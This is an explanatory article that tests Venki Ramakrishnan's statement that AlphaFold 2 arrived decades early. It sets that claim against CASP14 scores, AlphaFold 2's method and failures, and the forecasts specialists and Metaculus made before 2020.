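# Venki Ramakrishnan's statement that AlphaFold 2 came decades earlier than expected

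## What did Ramakrishnan say, and about which problem?

AlphaFold 2 is a computer program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind, a Google-owned artificial intelligence company in London, built it and entered it in CASP14, the 2020 round of a blind test called the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. On 30 November that year, DeepMind announced that the program's predictions were nearly as accurate as laboratory experiments. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and president of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of science, welcomed the result and said it had come decades earlier than expected.

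In DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the blog post that announced the result, Ramakrishnan called the computational work "a stunning advance on the protein-folding problem", which he described as "a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". He said the advance had "occurred decades before many people in the field would have predicted" and looked forward to seeing how it "will fundamentally change biological research".

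DeepMind set these words apart from the running text, along with two other endorsements. John Moult, the co-founder and chair of CASP, spoke of "a solution". Arthur Levinson, the head of the biotechnology company Calico, called AlphaFold "a once in a generation advance". Only Ramakrishnan said that the result had come earlier than people expected. All three endorsements appeared in the company's own announcement, and Ramakrishnan's included no reasons or examples. Journalists could question Moult, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, and Janet Thornton of the European Bioinformatics Institute at a press briefing, but the Science Media Centre's *fifty-year-old science challenge solved with AI* does not list Ramakrishnan among the speakers.

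Ramakrishnan is a structural biologist at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge. In 2000 his team experimentally solved the structure of the smaller of the two parts of the bacterial ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, and in 2009 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Thomas Steitz and Ada Yonath, as Frontline recounts. He knew firsthand how much work it took to find a structure in the laboratory, but he was not known for developing methods to predict structures.

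The announcement came on 30 November 2020, Ramakrishnan's last day as president, when the statistician Adrian Smith took over (Royal Society, 2020). Ramakrishnan did not mention AlphaFold in his *Anniversary Day Address 2020 from outgoing President of the Royal Society* (Ramakrishnan, 2020). He did say that earlier that year, after discussions with DeepMind's Hassabis and the mathematician Tim Gowers, he had convened DELVE, a group that analysed data on the Covid pandemic. He therefore already had a connection to the company when he praised its work, though that is no reason to discount the praise.

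### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are in the chain. Most chains fold into a particular compact shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Chemists who know the shape can look for a drug that fits into one of the protein's crevices, and biologists can work out how the protein does its job. Ramakrishnan (2017), in *Soul of a Molecular Machine*, compared biology without structures to studying a car without seeing how its parts fit together. One would know that petrol goes in, that carbon dioxide and water come out, and that the car somehow moves.

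For decades experimenters found most structures by X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal from many copies of a protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the positions of the atoms from the scattered rays. Ramakrishnan recalled in *Venki Ramakrishnan on the Biology of Death and Aging*, a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, that ribosome crystals took eight weeks to grow and were tiny. The team then had to carry them to a synchrotron, a powerful source of X-rays, and the first images were too blurred to show atoms. Cryo-electron microscopy, which needs no crystals and far less material, has since made such work much easier. Even so, according to DeepMind, a single structure could take years and require equipment worth millions of dollars. *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode about Jumper, estimates that a structure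 typically took about a year's work and $100,000.

At that rate, experiments could never keep up with genetic sequencing. By late 2020, biologists knew the sequences of about 180 million proteins, while the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, held about 170,000 entries, or roughly one for every thousand sequences.

The hope of closing the gap by calculation goes back to the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who showed in 1961 that the enzyme ribonuclease could refold by itself in a test tube after being unfolded. He concluded from such experiments that a protein's native structure, the shape in which it does its work, is its most stable one, and that this shape depends only on the amino acid sequence and the surrounding solution. Dill, Ozkan and colleagues (2008) point out in *The Protein Folding Problem* that the structure should therefore be the same whether a ribosome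 has just built the chain in a cell or a chemist has refolded it in a test tube. They also list rare exceptions, including insulin, in which the chain gets stuck in its working shape before reaching a more stable one. If Anfinsen was right about other proteins, a good enough calculation could determine the structure from the sequence without an experiment.

DeepMind counted the problem's fifty years from Anfinsen's Nobel lecture for the 1972 prize, which fits the age Ramakrishnan gave. Dill and colleagues date the problem to about 1960, when the first detailed protein structures proved unexpectedly irregular.

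Anfinsen's claim did not include a method for doing the calculation. In the late 1960s Cyrus Levinthal, an American molecular biologist, pointed out that trying every possible shape would not work, because the number of shapes multiplies with each residue. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take up just three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Levinthal's own estimate for a typical protein was 10^300. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021) write in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* that a protein of 100 residues would need about 10^52 years to fold by random search, yet most proteins that fold as a single unit do so in milliseconds to seconds.

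Real proteins therefore do not search at random. Levinthal's argument shows that neither nature nor computers can find a protein's folded structure by brute force. A cleverer method could still work, but the argument cannot be used to estimate how long people would need to find one.

Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994 to measure the progress of prediction methods. Every two years the organisers collect sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just determined, or soon will, but have not yet published. Competing groups have about three weeks to predict the structures from the sequences, and assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. Because the structures are unpublished, groups cannot tune their methods to match them. The first round had 35 groups and 24 target sequences; by 2006 there were more than 200 groups and more than 100 targets.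 Some targets resemble a protein of known structure, which groups can use as a template. The hardest, called "free modelling" targets, have no detectable relative in the archive.

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and calculate the percentage of residues that fall within a set distance of their true positions. They do this for four distances, from 1 to 8 ångströms (0.1 to 0.8 nanometres), and average the results. AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4.

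### Three problems under one name

In DeepMind's blog post, the "protein folding problem" meant working out what shapes proteins fold into, but biophysicists often use the term more broadly. Ken Dill and colleagues divide the problem into the folding code, the folding mechanism and the prediction of structure. Dill and Justin MacCallum kept this division in *The protein-folding problem, 50 years on* (2012), and the review *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* still used it in 2025.

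The folding code is the question of which forces make one sequence settle into the shape of ribonuclease and another into that of lysozyme, a different enzyme. Dill and colleagues argue that the most important is the hydrophobic interaction, the tendency of oily amino acids to gather in the middle of the protein, away from water. Experimenters have jumbled sequences so that little survived except the pattern of oily and water-loving amino acids, and the chains still folded into the expected shapes. But a folded protein is only 5 to 10 kilocalories per mole more stable than an unfolded one, so anyone who wants to calculate the shape from physics has to get the weaker forces right as well.

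The question about mechanism, known as Levinthal's puzzle, is how a chain finds its shape so quickly. Dill and colleagues picture the energies of all the possible shapes as a funnel, with many unstable shapes around the rim and very few stable ones at the bottom. A chain anywhere on the slope tends to move downhill. It forms small local pieces first and then assembles them, so it never has to search every possible shape. One piece of evidence is that proteins fold faster when most of their contacts are between residues close together along the chain. Bouatta and colleagues point out that much about these energy landscapes is still unclear, including how proteins avoid getting stuck in hollows on the way down.

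The remaining question is how to compute the structure from a given sequence. This practical question is the only one of the three that CASP tests. A group submits the positions of atoms, and its GDT_TS does not depend on whether those positions came from a simulation of physical forces, comparison with known proteins or a neural network that nobody can interpret.

The fast algorithm for prediction did not come from an understanding of the folding mechanism, though researchers once hoped it would. By 2008 Dill and colleagues were describing prediction as a task for machine learning as much as for physics, and the most successful entrants at CASP were relying heavily on the archive of known structures. AlphaFold 2 follows the same approach. DeepMind trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures in the archive and on large databases of sequences, and it compares each new protein with its evolutionary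 relatives. In 2021, direct simulations of the physics of folding could still handle only small proteins of about 10 to 80 residues.

Bouatta and colleagues conclude that success at prediction does not by itself explain how proteins fold or resolve Levinthal's paradox. They compare it to a powerful new experimental technique that provides the structure without adding to our understanding of the physics. Ramakrishnan had worried about this kind of result in 2017, three years before CASP14. He said that scientists analysing microscope data know what their algorithms are doing and feel that they understand the results, but when neural networks reach a conclusion, "we have no idea how; we just know the general process".

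### What the statement commits Ramakrishnan to

Ramakrishnan's first sentence is careful. An advance on a problem that Dill divides into three parts may be an advance on only one of them, and the words "computational work" suggest prediction. Ramakrishnan did not write that DeepMind had solved the problem, but others did, and the two claims were soon repeated together. Bouatta and colleagues report the CASP organisers' announcement that DeepMind had "solved" protein folding and in the next sentence quote Ramakrishnan on the "stunning advance", as though he were agreeing. He could be right even if the organisers had overstated the result.

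Ramakrishnan has since commented on his forecast that AlphaFold 2 would change biological research. He told Carroll in 2024 that predictive algorithms were "having a big impact in structural biology". In an interview that October with Viktoria Levkanicova (2024), in *NSLive 2024*, he called AlphaFold "a fantastic tool" and said that the days when someone could spend twenty years on one structure were over. He added that the next challenge was to show proteins in context, interacting with their targets, and that although AlphaFold 3, a later version, had had some successes with smaller structures, "the bulk of the work is still very much experimental". These remarks are about how useful AlphaFold is, so they don't affect the claim that it came early.

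That claim is vague. "Decades" means at least twenty years, so the people Ramakrishnan had in mind would have had to expect such a result in 2040 or later. He did not say who they were, and "many" need not mean most, so the sentence could be true even if plenty of other specialists had expected the result much sooner. "The field" might be structural biology as a whole, most of whose members determine structures by experiment, or the much smaller community that enters CASP and had followed its scores from round to round. Those two groups need not have expected the same date. It is also unclear whether the prediction was about a program that scores above 90 at CASP or an answer to the whole folding problem, which many would surely have expected later. "Would have predicted" describes what people would have said if asked, and they may never have been asked.

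Ramakrishnan had used similar words before. In 2017, discussing what electron microscopy was beginning to reveal about the cell's large molecular machines, he said that things which "everybody thought were too difficult and would take decades and decades" were now being solved. He also admitted that he would never have predicted that a computer would beat the world champion at Go. The phrase in the 2020 statement may therefore owe something to habit, or it may equally be the honest impression of someone who had spent a career among structural biologists and had already seen one supposedly distant goal reached early. That impression is useful, but it is one person's report of what other people thought, and it can be checked against the dates and odds those people put on record before November 2020.

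## How accurate was AlphaFold 2 at CASP14?

The result that Ramakrishnan praised is usually summarized by one number, a median GDT_TS of 92.4. To judge that score, readers need to know what it means in practice and how high an experimentally determined structure would score.

### The score and the results

The four distances behind GDT_TS are 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and the score looks at one atom per residue, the central carbon that carries the side chain. If P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström, P2 the percentage within 2, and so on, then

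GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If 70 per cent of the residues lie within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2, 96 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is (70 + 90 + 96 + 100) / 4 = 89. A residue 50 ångströms out of place lowers the score no more than one that is 9 ångströms out. A single loose end therefore has a limited effect on the score, but it can greatly increase the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which squares every distance before averaging.

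A GDT_TS score below about 20 usually means a roughly random shape. Above 50, the chain normally follows the right path, according to the organisers' overview of the round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). Bouatta and colleagues use the rule of thumb that the overall arrangement is correct at 70, and that the atomic details, including the side chains, are also correct at 90. GDT_TS does not measure side chains, but predictions with a backbone this accurate tend to get them right too.

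Even in free modelling, AlphaFold 2's median score was 87.0. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that, over all classes, it scored above 90 on 58 of 92 domains and above 70 on 87 of them. DeepMind's press release, which phys.org reprinted as *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020), put the average error at about 1.6 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom. The team's Nature paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), gives a smaller figure, a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. That measure leaves out the 5 per cent of residues that fit worst, to guard against oddities in the crystal structures, though the team concedes that this sometimes hides genuine mistakes. With side chains included, the error was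 1.5 ångströms for AlphaFold 2 and 3.5 for the next best method.

*CASP14*, a post written that week for the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog by a doctoral student who attended the conference, gives a less favourable average. The first-ranked predictions have a mean RMSD of 3.8 ångströms, and only 36 per cent of them are under 2. A few very inaccurate predictions can raise a mean. The calculation may also have included whole chains, in which a small error in the angle between two domains displaces many atoms.

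CASP ranks the groups by z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a prediction lies above or below the average for its target. For the official table, *TS Analysis*, CASP removes the worst outliers, recalculates the z-scores and adds them up for each group. AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up, David Baker's group, scored 90.8. These totals measure performance relative to the other groups, so they do not mean that AlphaFold 2's predictions were 2.7 times as accurate as the runner-up's.

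The gap was large for ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes Covid-19 and one of the free modelling targets. *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) reports a score of 87.0 for AlphaFold 2's prediction and 42.9 for the next best, which arranged most of the protein roughly correctly but misplaced the strand at one end. Over the whole round, other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets.

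### Which predictions count

Published target counts differ because CASP splits many proteins into pieces. The organisers received structures of 52 proteins and complexes, released 68 modelling targets and assessed 96 units. The official ranking covers 92 domains because it leaves out "server only" targets, which were not open to all groups. The Nature paper uses a sample of 87 domains, which is unrelated to the count of 87 domains that scored above 70.

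The 92 domains are not all independent tests, because about a tenth of them came from a single protein. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that nine of the targets came from one very large RNA polymerase, an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria.

Each group could submit five predictions per target, ranked in order of preference. The counts of 58 and 87 domains use the best of the five, which nobody could have identified with certainty without the experimental structure. On average this makes little difference, since AlphaFold 2's mean score was 88.8 for the best prediction and 88.0 for the one it ranked first.

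The difficulty of the target matters more. For each of the easiest targets, the best score was at least 90. For the 38 hardest, Kinch and colleagues counted 33 first-ranked predictions above 70 but only 14 above 90. The widely repeated statement that AlphaFold 2 matched experiment on two-thirds of the targets is thus an average over proteins with good templates and proteins without them. For proteins without good templates, the share was a little over a third.

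### Why 90 stands for experimental accuracy

According to DeepMind's press release, CASP's chair John Moult regarded a score of around 90 as "informally" competitive with experiment. The figure comes from earlier rounds of CASP, in which the best predictions for the easiest targets levelled off at about 90. Experimental structures contain errors, so even a perfect method would not score 100, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues took 90 to be the practical limit. AlphaFold 2 then averaged about 95 on the easiest targets, which suggests that 90 was partly a limit of the older methods. Bouatta and colleagues put experimental accuracy above 95.

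Some predictions may also have scored too low. In a crystal, each protein molecule presses against its neighbours, which can bend its loops. Daniel Rigden, one of the CASP assessors, examined 105 residues in seven targets where the best predictions disagreed with experiment, and found that 64 were close to such contacts. The predictors had no information about the crystals. The organisers infer that the predictions are probably closer to the protein's natural shape in those places, though the evidence would be stronger with a count of how many well-predicted residues were also close to contacts.

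Flexible regions raise a similar difficulty. The Oxford post at first described a 30-residue loop of ORF8 as a clear failure. Within days another researcher pointed to a newer experimental structure in which the loop looked much more like the prediction.

The quality of the experiments varied too. Predictions agreed less well with blurrier crystal structures and with structures from cryo-electron microscopy. The hardest targets mostly had structures of these kinds, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell whether lower scores on hard proteins reflected worse predictions, worse experiments or both.

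CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), was less guarded. It said that at scores above 90, the remaining differences were small and about the size expected from experimental error. The crystallographer John Helliwell, in *DeepMind and CASP14* (2020), objected that this had to be checked case by case and atom by atom. He distinguished a protein's fold, the path traced by its central carbons, from its structure, the position of every atom, on which its function depends. Crystallographers have an index for estimating how precisely they have placed their atoms, and in December 2020 he saw no equivalent for predictions. The Nature paper later answered part of his objection by reporting all-atom errors and testing AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates.

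Others compared AlphaFold 2's error with the typical resolution of a crystal structure, about 2.5 ångströms. The Oxford post made this comparison, then added a correction calling it "an apples to oranges comparison". Resolution describes how fine the detail in the data is, and crystallographers can place atoms with an error much smaller than the resolution.

A better check came from laboratories that used the predictions. To interpret X-ray data, crystallographers often start from an approximate model of the protein, and the method fails if the model is too far off. Henning Tidow's group had struggled with a bacterial membrane protein for about two years and solved its structure within hours of receiving DeepMind's prediction. Another group compared its structure with the prediction and found that it had built one residue the wrong way round. Both cases show accuracy that does not depend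 on CASP's scoring, though neither proves that 90 is the right threshold.

### How AlphaFold 2 worked

The program first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. Positions that mutate together are often in contact. If one residue's electric charge changes, for example, its neighbour may have to change too for the protein to hold together. Jumper and colleagues describe a network that keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue, and the other has an entry for every pair of residues. Forty-eight successive blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, update each table using the other. They rely on attention, a technique also used in language models, in which the network learns which entries should influence which. The entries for different pairs must also be consistent, because the distances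 from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. The network therefore adjusts each pair using the other two sides of such triangles.

The AlphaFold of 2018 predicted distances between residues and left a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 produces the coordinates directly. It treats every residue as a free-floating rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and shifts and turns them into position. The network then refines the structure by feeding its output back in several times. It also estimates how reliable the prediction is for each residue. DeepMind trained it on structures released by April 2018 and on the network's own most confident predictions for some 350,000 other sequences. Accuracy drops substantially when the alignment of related sequences contains fewer than about 30. The team also tested the system on 3,144 newer protein chains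 with no close relative in the training data. The median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms, measured over whole chains rather than single domains, so the CASP result was not due to a favourable selection of targets.

### The poor predictions

Five domains scored below 70. Experimenters had determined the structures of two of them, T1027 and T1029, by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which provides evidence of which hydrogen atoms lie close together in a dissolved protein. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) re-examined the NMR measurements to see whether AlphaFold 2's predictions or the experimental structures were wrong.

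T1027 is a light-producing enzyme from a marine animal, and parts of it are constantly moving. In the experimental structure, a helix from the start of the chain sits in a pocket at the core. AlphaFold 2 put a helix from the other end of the chain in that pocket, and scored about 67 on the parts that stay still. The measurements fit the experimental structure better, although a few signals would make sense if a small share of the molecules took the predicted shape.

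AlphaFold 2 scored only 47 on T1029, a bacterial protein that helps regulate biofilms, but the fault lay in the experimental structure. More than half of all CASP14 predictions for the protein fitted the NMR data better than the published structure did. Huang and colleagues reanalysed the data and produced a revised structure, and AlphaFold 2's prediction scored about 90 against it. They had used that prediction as a guide, so the agreement is not fully independent. However, the revised structure also fits the data better than the published one did, and slightly better than the prediction does.

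Bouatta and colleagues suggested that AlphaFold 2 might predict the shapes proteins take in crystals, because it learned mostly from crystal structures. Later evidence counts against this being a general weakness. *Blind Assessment of Monomeric AlphaFold2 Protein Structure Models with Experimental NMR Data* tested nine small proteins that were not in the training data, and the predictions fitted the NMR measurements well.

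The other three failures involved parts of larger assemblies. T1047s1 belongs to a ring of dozens of copies in the bacterial flagellum, the whip-like tail bacteria use to swim. Each copy contributes a piece of itself to its neighbour, and CASP gave the predictors no details of the assembly. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore decline to call the result a failure of computation. But the swapped piece accounts for only part of the error. AlphaFold 2's first prediction scored 50.5, and the score rose only to 59.7 when Kinch and colleagues compared it with a version of the target without that piece. The program also placed a long sheet at the wrong angle to the rest of the protein.

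### Help by hand

DeepMind entered the "human" category, which allowed its researchers to intervene. One person at a time, on a weekly rota, ran the system and checked its confidence scores. DeepMind submitted almost all the predictions unchanged, but Jumper and colleagues describe three substantial interventions.

The most laborious manual intervention was for the RNA polymerase T1044, whose pieces CASP had released as separate targets. The search found very few related sequences for four of the pieces. Searching with the full chain of 2,180 residues found more, but the network had trained on fragments of 256 residues and could not fold a chain that long properly. The team cut the larger alignment into domain-sized sections, folded each one, and used several of the results as templates for the whole chain. The average score across the nine domains rose from 67.4 to 85.4, and one domain went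 from 16.6 to 83.3. DeepMind then retrained the network on longer fragments while the contest was still running, and the improved version reached 86.5 on the same domains without manual intervention.

Another target, T1024, was difficult because the protein has more than one correct shape. It pumps substances out of bacteria and opens alternately towards the inside and the outside of the cell. AlphaFold 2's five predictions were almost identical, so the researchers thinned out the alignment and supplied templates of the other shape to force an alternative. The experimental structure turned out to face outwards, and one of the forced predictions, ranked third, was the best match anyone submitted.

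Together the interventions raised DeepMind's average first-ranked score by 1.14 points over what the automatic system would have scored at the time. When the team reran every target on the system as it stood at the end of CASP14, the hand-adjusted predictions were ahead by only 0.01 points.

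## When had specialists expected this result?

Few specialists had put a date on accurate structure prediction before November 2020. Most of what they have said about their expectations dates from after the announcement. Such recollections are weaker evidence than a printed forecast, whose wording and date are fixed. Someone surprised by a result may remember their earlier doubts as firmer than they were, and scientists often praise a rival's work by saying that nobody saw it coming. People also make the opposite mistake and come to believe that they expected an event all along. Because these errors run in opposite directions, adding or subtracting a few years cannot correct for both.

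### Forecasts made before CASP14

Most early forecasts did not include dates. In 1997 the New York Times headlined its report on the second CASP "Proteins 1, Computer 0". One of the organisers told the newspaper that the results were encouraging but "still a very long way from anything that could be useful" (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*).

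John Moult joked about the question to the journalist Bill O'Neill, who was writing about scientific competitions: "I always say five years. Been saying that for about 20 years now" (*Prices for Ingenuity*, 2005). More seriously, he said that if researchers found good ways to refine a rough model, predictions based on a closely related known structure could quickly become competitive with experiment, but he found it "hard to call" when that would happen. David Baker was more hopeful but also gave no date. He thought researchers would not rely on experiments alone for much longer. His group could accurately predict the structures of about a third of the very small proteins it had tried, those with fewer than 85 residues, and he blamed its failures on a lack of computing power.

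In 2007 Dill and four co-authors published a review called *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?*, but its abstract gives no date. The review describes folding as "once regarded as a grand challenge" and structure prediction as already "quite good". In August 2008 the journal Science ran a feature entitled "Problem Solved* (*sort of)", in which Dill, Andrej Sali and other protein scientists discussed the history of the research and its next steps, according to UCSF's *Predicting protein shape*. A 2018 review, *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*, observed that many people had already claimed the problem was solved. It doubted that the question was still relevant, since methods and proteins varied so much.

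None of this suggests that specialists expected to wait until 2040. But "quite good" in 2007 meant far short of what AlphaFold 2 achieved, and a specialist could be satisfied with progress on easy proteins while having no idea when the structures of hard ones would be predictable. For the hard proteins, the best guide was CASP's own record.

### The plateau and the climb

At the first CASP, in 1994, predictions for proteins without a template were essentially random. Over the next few rounds, better tools for searching sequence databases found more distant relatives of known structure, which helped mainly with moderately difficult targets. Lupas and colleagues, who were among the assessors at CASP14, describe a near standstill from CASP5 in 2002 until CASP12 in 2016, during which some in the field wondered whether anyone would ever find a solution. *Go with the fold*, a Chemistry World feature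 by Crow, reports that the community was close to abandoning the competition before the 2014 round.

Progress restarted when researchers found a better way to read the evolutionary record. They had long known that residues in contact tend to mutate together, but many pairs that mutate together are not in contact. If residue A touches B and B touches C, for example, A and C may also mutate together. From around 2010, new statistical methods considered all the pairs at once and could separate direct links from indirect ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues show the effect on contact prediction in their 2019 report on CASP13. They took each group's most confident predictions for residues far apart along the chain and counted how many of the pairs lay within 8 ångströms of each other. The best methods had for many years been right a little over 20 per cent of the time, but they reached 47 per cent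 at CASP12 and 70 per cent at CASP13, in 2018.

Deep learning produced the second jump. A table showing which residues touch each other can be treated as an image, and neural networks were already good at images. The networks also needed fewer related sequences than the statistical methods, and could estimate distances as well as contacts. According to Lupas and colleagues, the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60 at CASP13.

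DeepMind's first AlphaFold led CASP13, though it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed with a neural network of his own, compared the gains that year with the average gain per round between CASP10 and CASP12. The runner-up's gain was almost exactly average, and AlphaFold's was about 1.8 times as large. AlQuraishi (2018), in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, offered a partial explanation. One academic group had learned to predict distances and another had a better procedure for folding the chain, but they worked separately and in competition, so neither had both advances. AlphaFold made both at once. Without it, he thought, their combined effect might have appeared at CASP14.

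The organisers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, wrote that for single proteins with enough known relatives, the new methods "essentially solve" the problem of predicting the overall path of the chain. This is the coarse version of the problem, and a score of about 50 is enough to meet it. They gave no timetable for predicting the finer details.

### Extending the line

In December 2018, AlQuraishi wrote that if the trend continued, including AlphaFold's contribution, the average score would reach about 85 "perhaps in two CASPs, i.e. four years", and people could then call the problem solved for overall shape. This forecast, for 2022, is the clearest dated one by a specialist from before CASP14.

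He attached several warnings to this estimate. He saw "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue without new ideas. The best methods were much further from success on a stricter version of the score, which halves the four distances. He also thought that some people had left the conference too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field could not be repeated. The next May, he published a revised version as a journal letter, *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), which changed the estimate to about five years and added that the problem "remains far from solved", especially for practical uses such as drug discovery.

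How far ahead of the trend AlphaFold 2 was depends almost entirely on where the trend begins. AlphaFold's typical free modelling score at CASP13 was roughly 58, a gain of 18 points in one round if the level before it was 40. Dividing that gain by AlQuraishi's 1.8 gives 10 points for an ordinary round of the 2010s. Spreading it instead over all eight rounds since 2002, on the assumption that the score had stayed near 40 throughout the plateau, gives 2.25 points a round.

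| Assumption | Points per round | First round above 90 | First round to reach 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plateau returns | 0 | Never | Never |
| Average since 2002 | 2.25 | 2048 | 2044 |
| Ordinary round of the 2010s | 10 | 2026 | 2024 |
| The 2018 jump repeats | 18 | 2022 | 2022 |

The last column uses 87 because that was AlphaFold 2's median score in free modelling. By these figures, it reached that score two years earlier than the steepest line projected, four years earlier than the middle one and 24 years earlier than the long-run average. So two people could in good faith get dates more than twenty years apart from the same scores, depending on whether they thought the plateau or the recent climb was the exception.

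These calculations are rough because they mix the best scores from any group with AlphaFold's own, and the steepest line is based on a single round. Scores cannot exceed 100, but a straight line rising 18 points a round would reach 112 in 2024. The last points are also harder to gain because they depend on fine detail.

One way to allow for the ceiling is to use the ratio of points won to points missing. When the score rose from 40 to 58, this ratio slightly more than doubled, from about 0.67 (40:60) to 1.38 (58:42). If it kept rising by the same factor, the score would reach about 74 in 2020, 86 in 2022 and 92 in 2024.

 

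This curve passes 90 one round later than the steepest straight line. Its value for 2022 is very close to AlQuraishi's forecast of 85, a level AlphaFold 2 reached in half the time.

### The odds on Metaculus

Non-specialists had made a forecast too. From early 2019, volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus estimated a more than 80 per cent chance of a breakthrough before 2031 in accurately predicting protein structure.

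Six rounds of CASP would take place in that period. If each had the same chance of producing the breakthrough, 80 per cent overall means about 24 per cent per round, and the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent at the third round, in 2024. On that assumption, the forecasters gave AlphaFold 2's success in 2020 a chance of about one in four. The date would have surprised them, but they saw less than a 20 per cent chance of waiting until 2031 or later, let alone 2040.

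The comparison is imperfect because AlphaFold 2 technically did not meet the question's strict definition of a breakthrough. A later listing of the question, beside Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), shows odds of 99 per cent and no resolution. A Metaculus essay published after CASP14 points out that predictions had become too accurate for an improvement of this size to really happen again unless CASP changed what it measured.

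These odds came up in a 2021 online debate about whether AI advances smoothly or in leaps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that AlphaFold 2 had surprised the sort of people who found the researcher Paul Christiano's case for gradual progress convincing. Another participant checked this against Metaculus, whose forecasters tended to share Christiano's outlook. He concluded that the breakthrough itself had not surprised them much, though its early arrival probably had, and that the data were too sparse to settle the argument.

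The crowd's forecasts are not fully reliable either. Together, 127 forecasters gave Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, a 90 per cent chance of winning CASP15 in 2022, but it did not win.

### What specialists remembered afterwards

AlQuraishi's memories are the most useful because readers can compare them with what he wrote at the time. In December 2020 some people on Twitter credited him with having predicted the result. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, replied that he "most certainly had not". His published forecast was about the overall shape of proteins. He recalled that he had privately expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, and a typical error of about 4 ångströms by 2022, whereas AlphaFold 2's was 1.6. He might even have said that such accuracy was impossible without simulating the physics.

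He also said that when he heard DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of around 80, which would have meant doing in two years what he had expected to take four. He learned the real figure a few days later. His account is believable partly because it is unflattering to him, but the unpublished part still puts the result about eight years early, well short of decades.

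Janet Thornton had been more pessimistic. She told the science journalist Vivien Marx that she had not expected the field to get this far in her lifetime. By then she had known the problem for more than forty years, so her remark fits Ramakrishnan's "decades" better than anything AlQuraishi wrote. But in Marx's *Episode 1, Predicting protein structure*, a podcast for Nature Methods, Thornton also said that she had run out of ideas in the 1990s, moved on to other work and mostly stopped going to CASP meetings. Her former student David Jones kept her informed.

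Jones, of University College London, had stayed in the field and had advised DeepMind on the first AlphaFold. He was confident that the company would win CASP14, but the size of its lead shocked him, and he wrongly assumed that it had found a new source of information about proteins. He guessed that universities would have needed about ten more years to reach a similar result, but said they might never have reached one.

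The biology blog Why Evolution Is True gave a similar figure the day after the announcement. Its post *Has the problem of protein folding been solved* (2020) says people had thought that AI would need at least ten years to match experimental methods, but does not identify them.

The best evidence of surprise comes from the assessors, who saw the predictions in the summer of 2020 without knowing who had made them. At an online meeting that August, Nick Grishin remarked that group 427 was either close to solving the folding problem or had somehow cheated. Lupas and his colleagues proposed a test using their X-ray data for a membrane protein. They had failed to solve its structure for almost a decade, so nobody could have looked up the answer. With the group's models, they solved it readily. They published this account only in 2021, but the test shows that they had taken the possibility of cheating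 seriously.

Of these four or five people, those who followed CASP closely spoke of about ten years, and the one who had stepped back spoke of a lifetime. The group is too small to establish a pattern, but the difference would make sense if outsiders remembered the years of little progress and insiders had seen the later improvement.

### Would another group have got there soon?

In 2021 Baker's group released RoseTTAFold, a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. In *Solution of the protein structure prediction problem at last*, Agard, Bowman and colleagues (2022) named both programs as the usual starting point for protein scientists. An academic laboratory came this close within months, so perhaps DeepMind was only slightly ahead, even if its result surprised everyone.

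The timing weakens that argument. Baker's group built RoseTTAFold after DeepMind had outlined its method at the CASP14 conference. AlQuraishi complained that the talk gave almost no detail, but it did present the main ideas. It also showed that the goal was achievable, which nobody had known before. RoseTTAFold is good evidence that others could follow quickly, but little evidence of how long they would have taken without DeepMind's lead.

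The other entries at CASP14 are a better guide, since those groups had seen only the first AlphaFold. AlQuraishi judged that the runner-up was about where he had expected the field to be in 2022. But on the hardest targets, the next best predictions scored below 60, while AlphaFold 2 usually scored above 80. Those next best predictions scored no higher than the leading ones in 2018, although the 2020 targets were more difficult.

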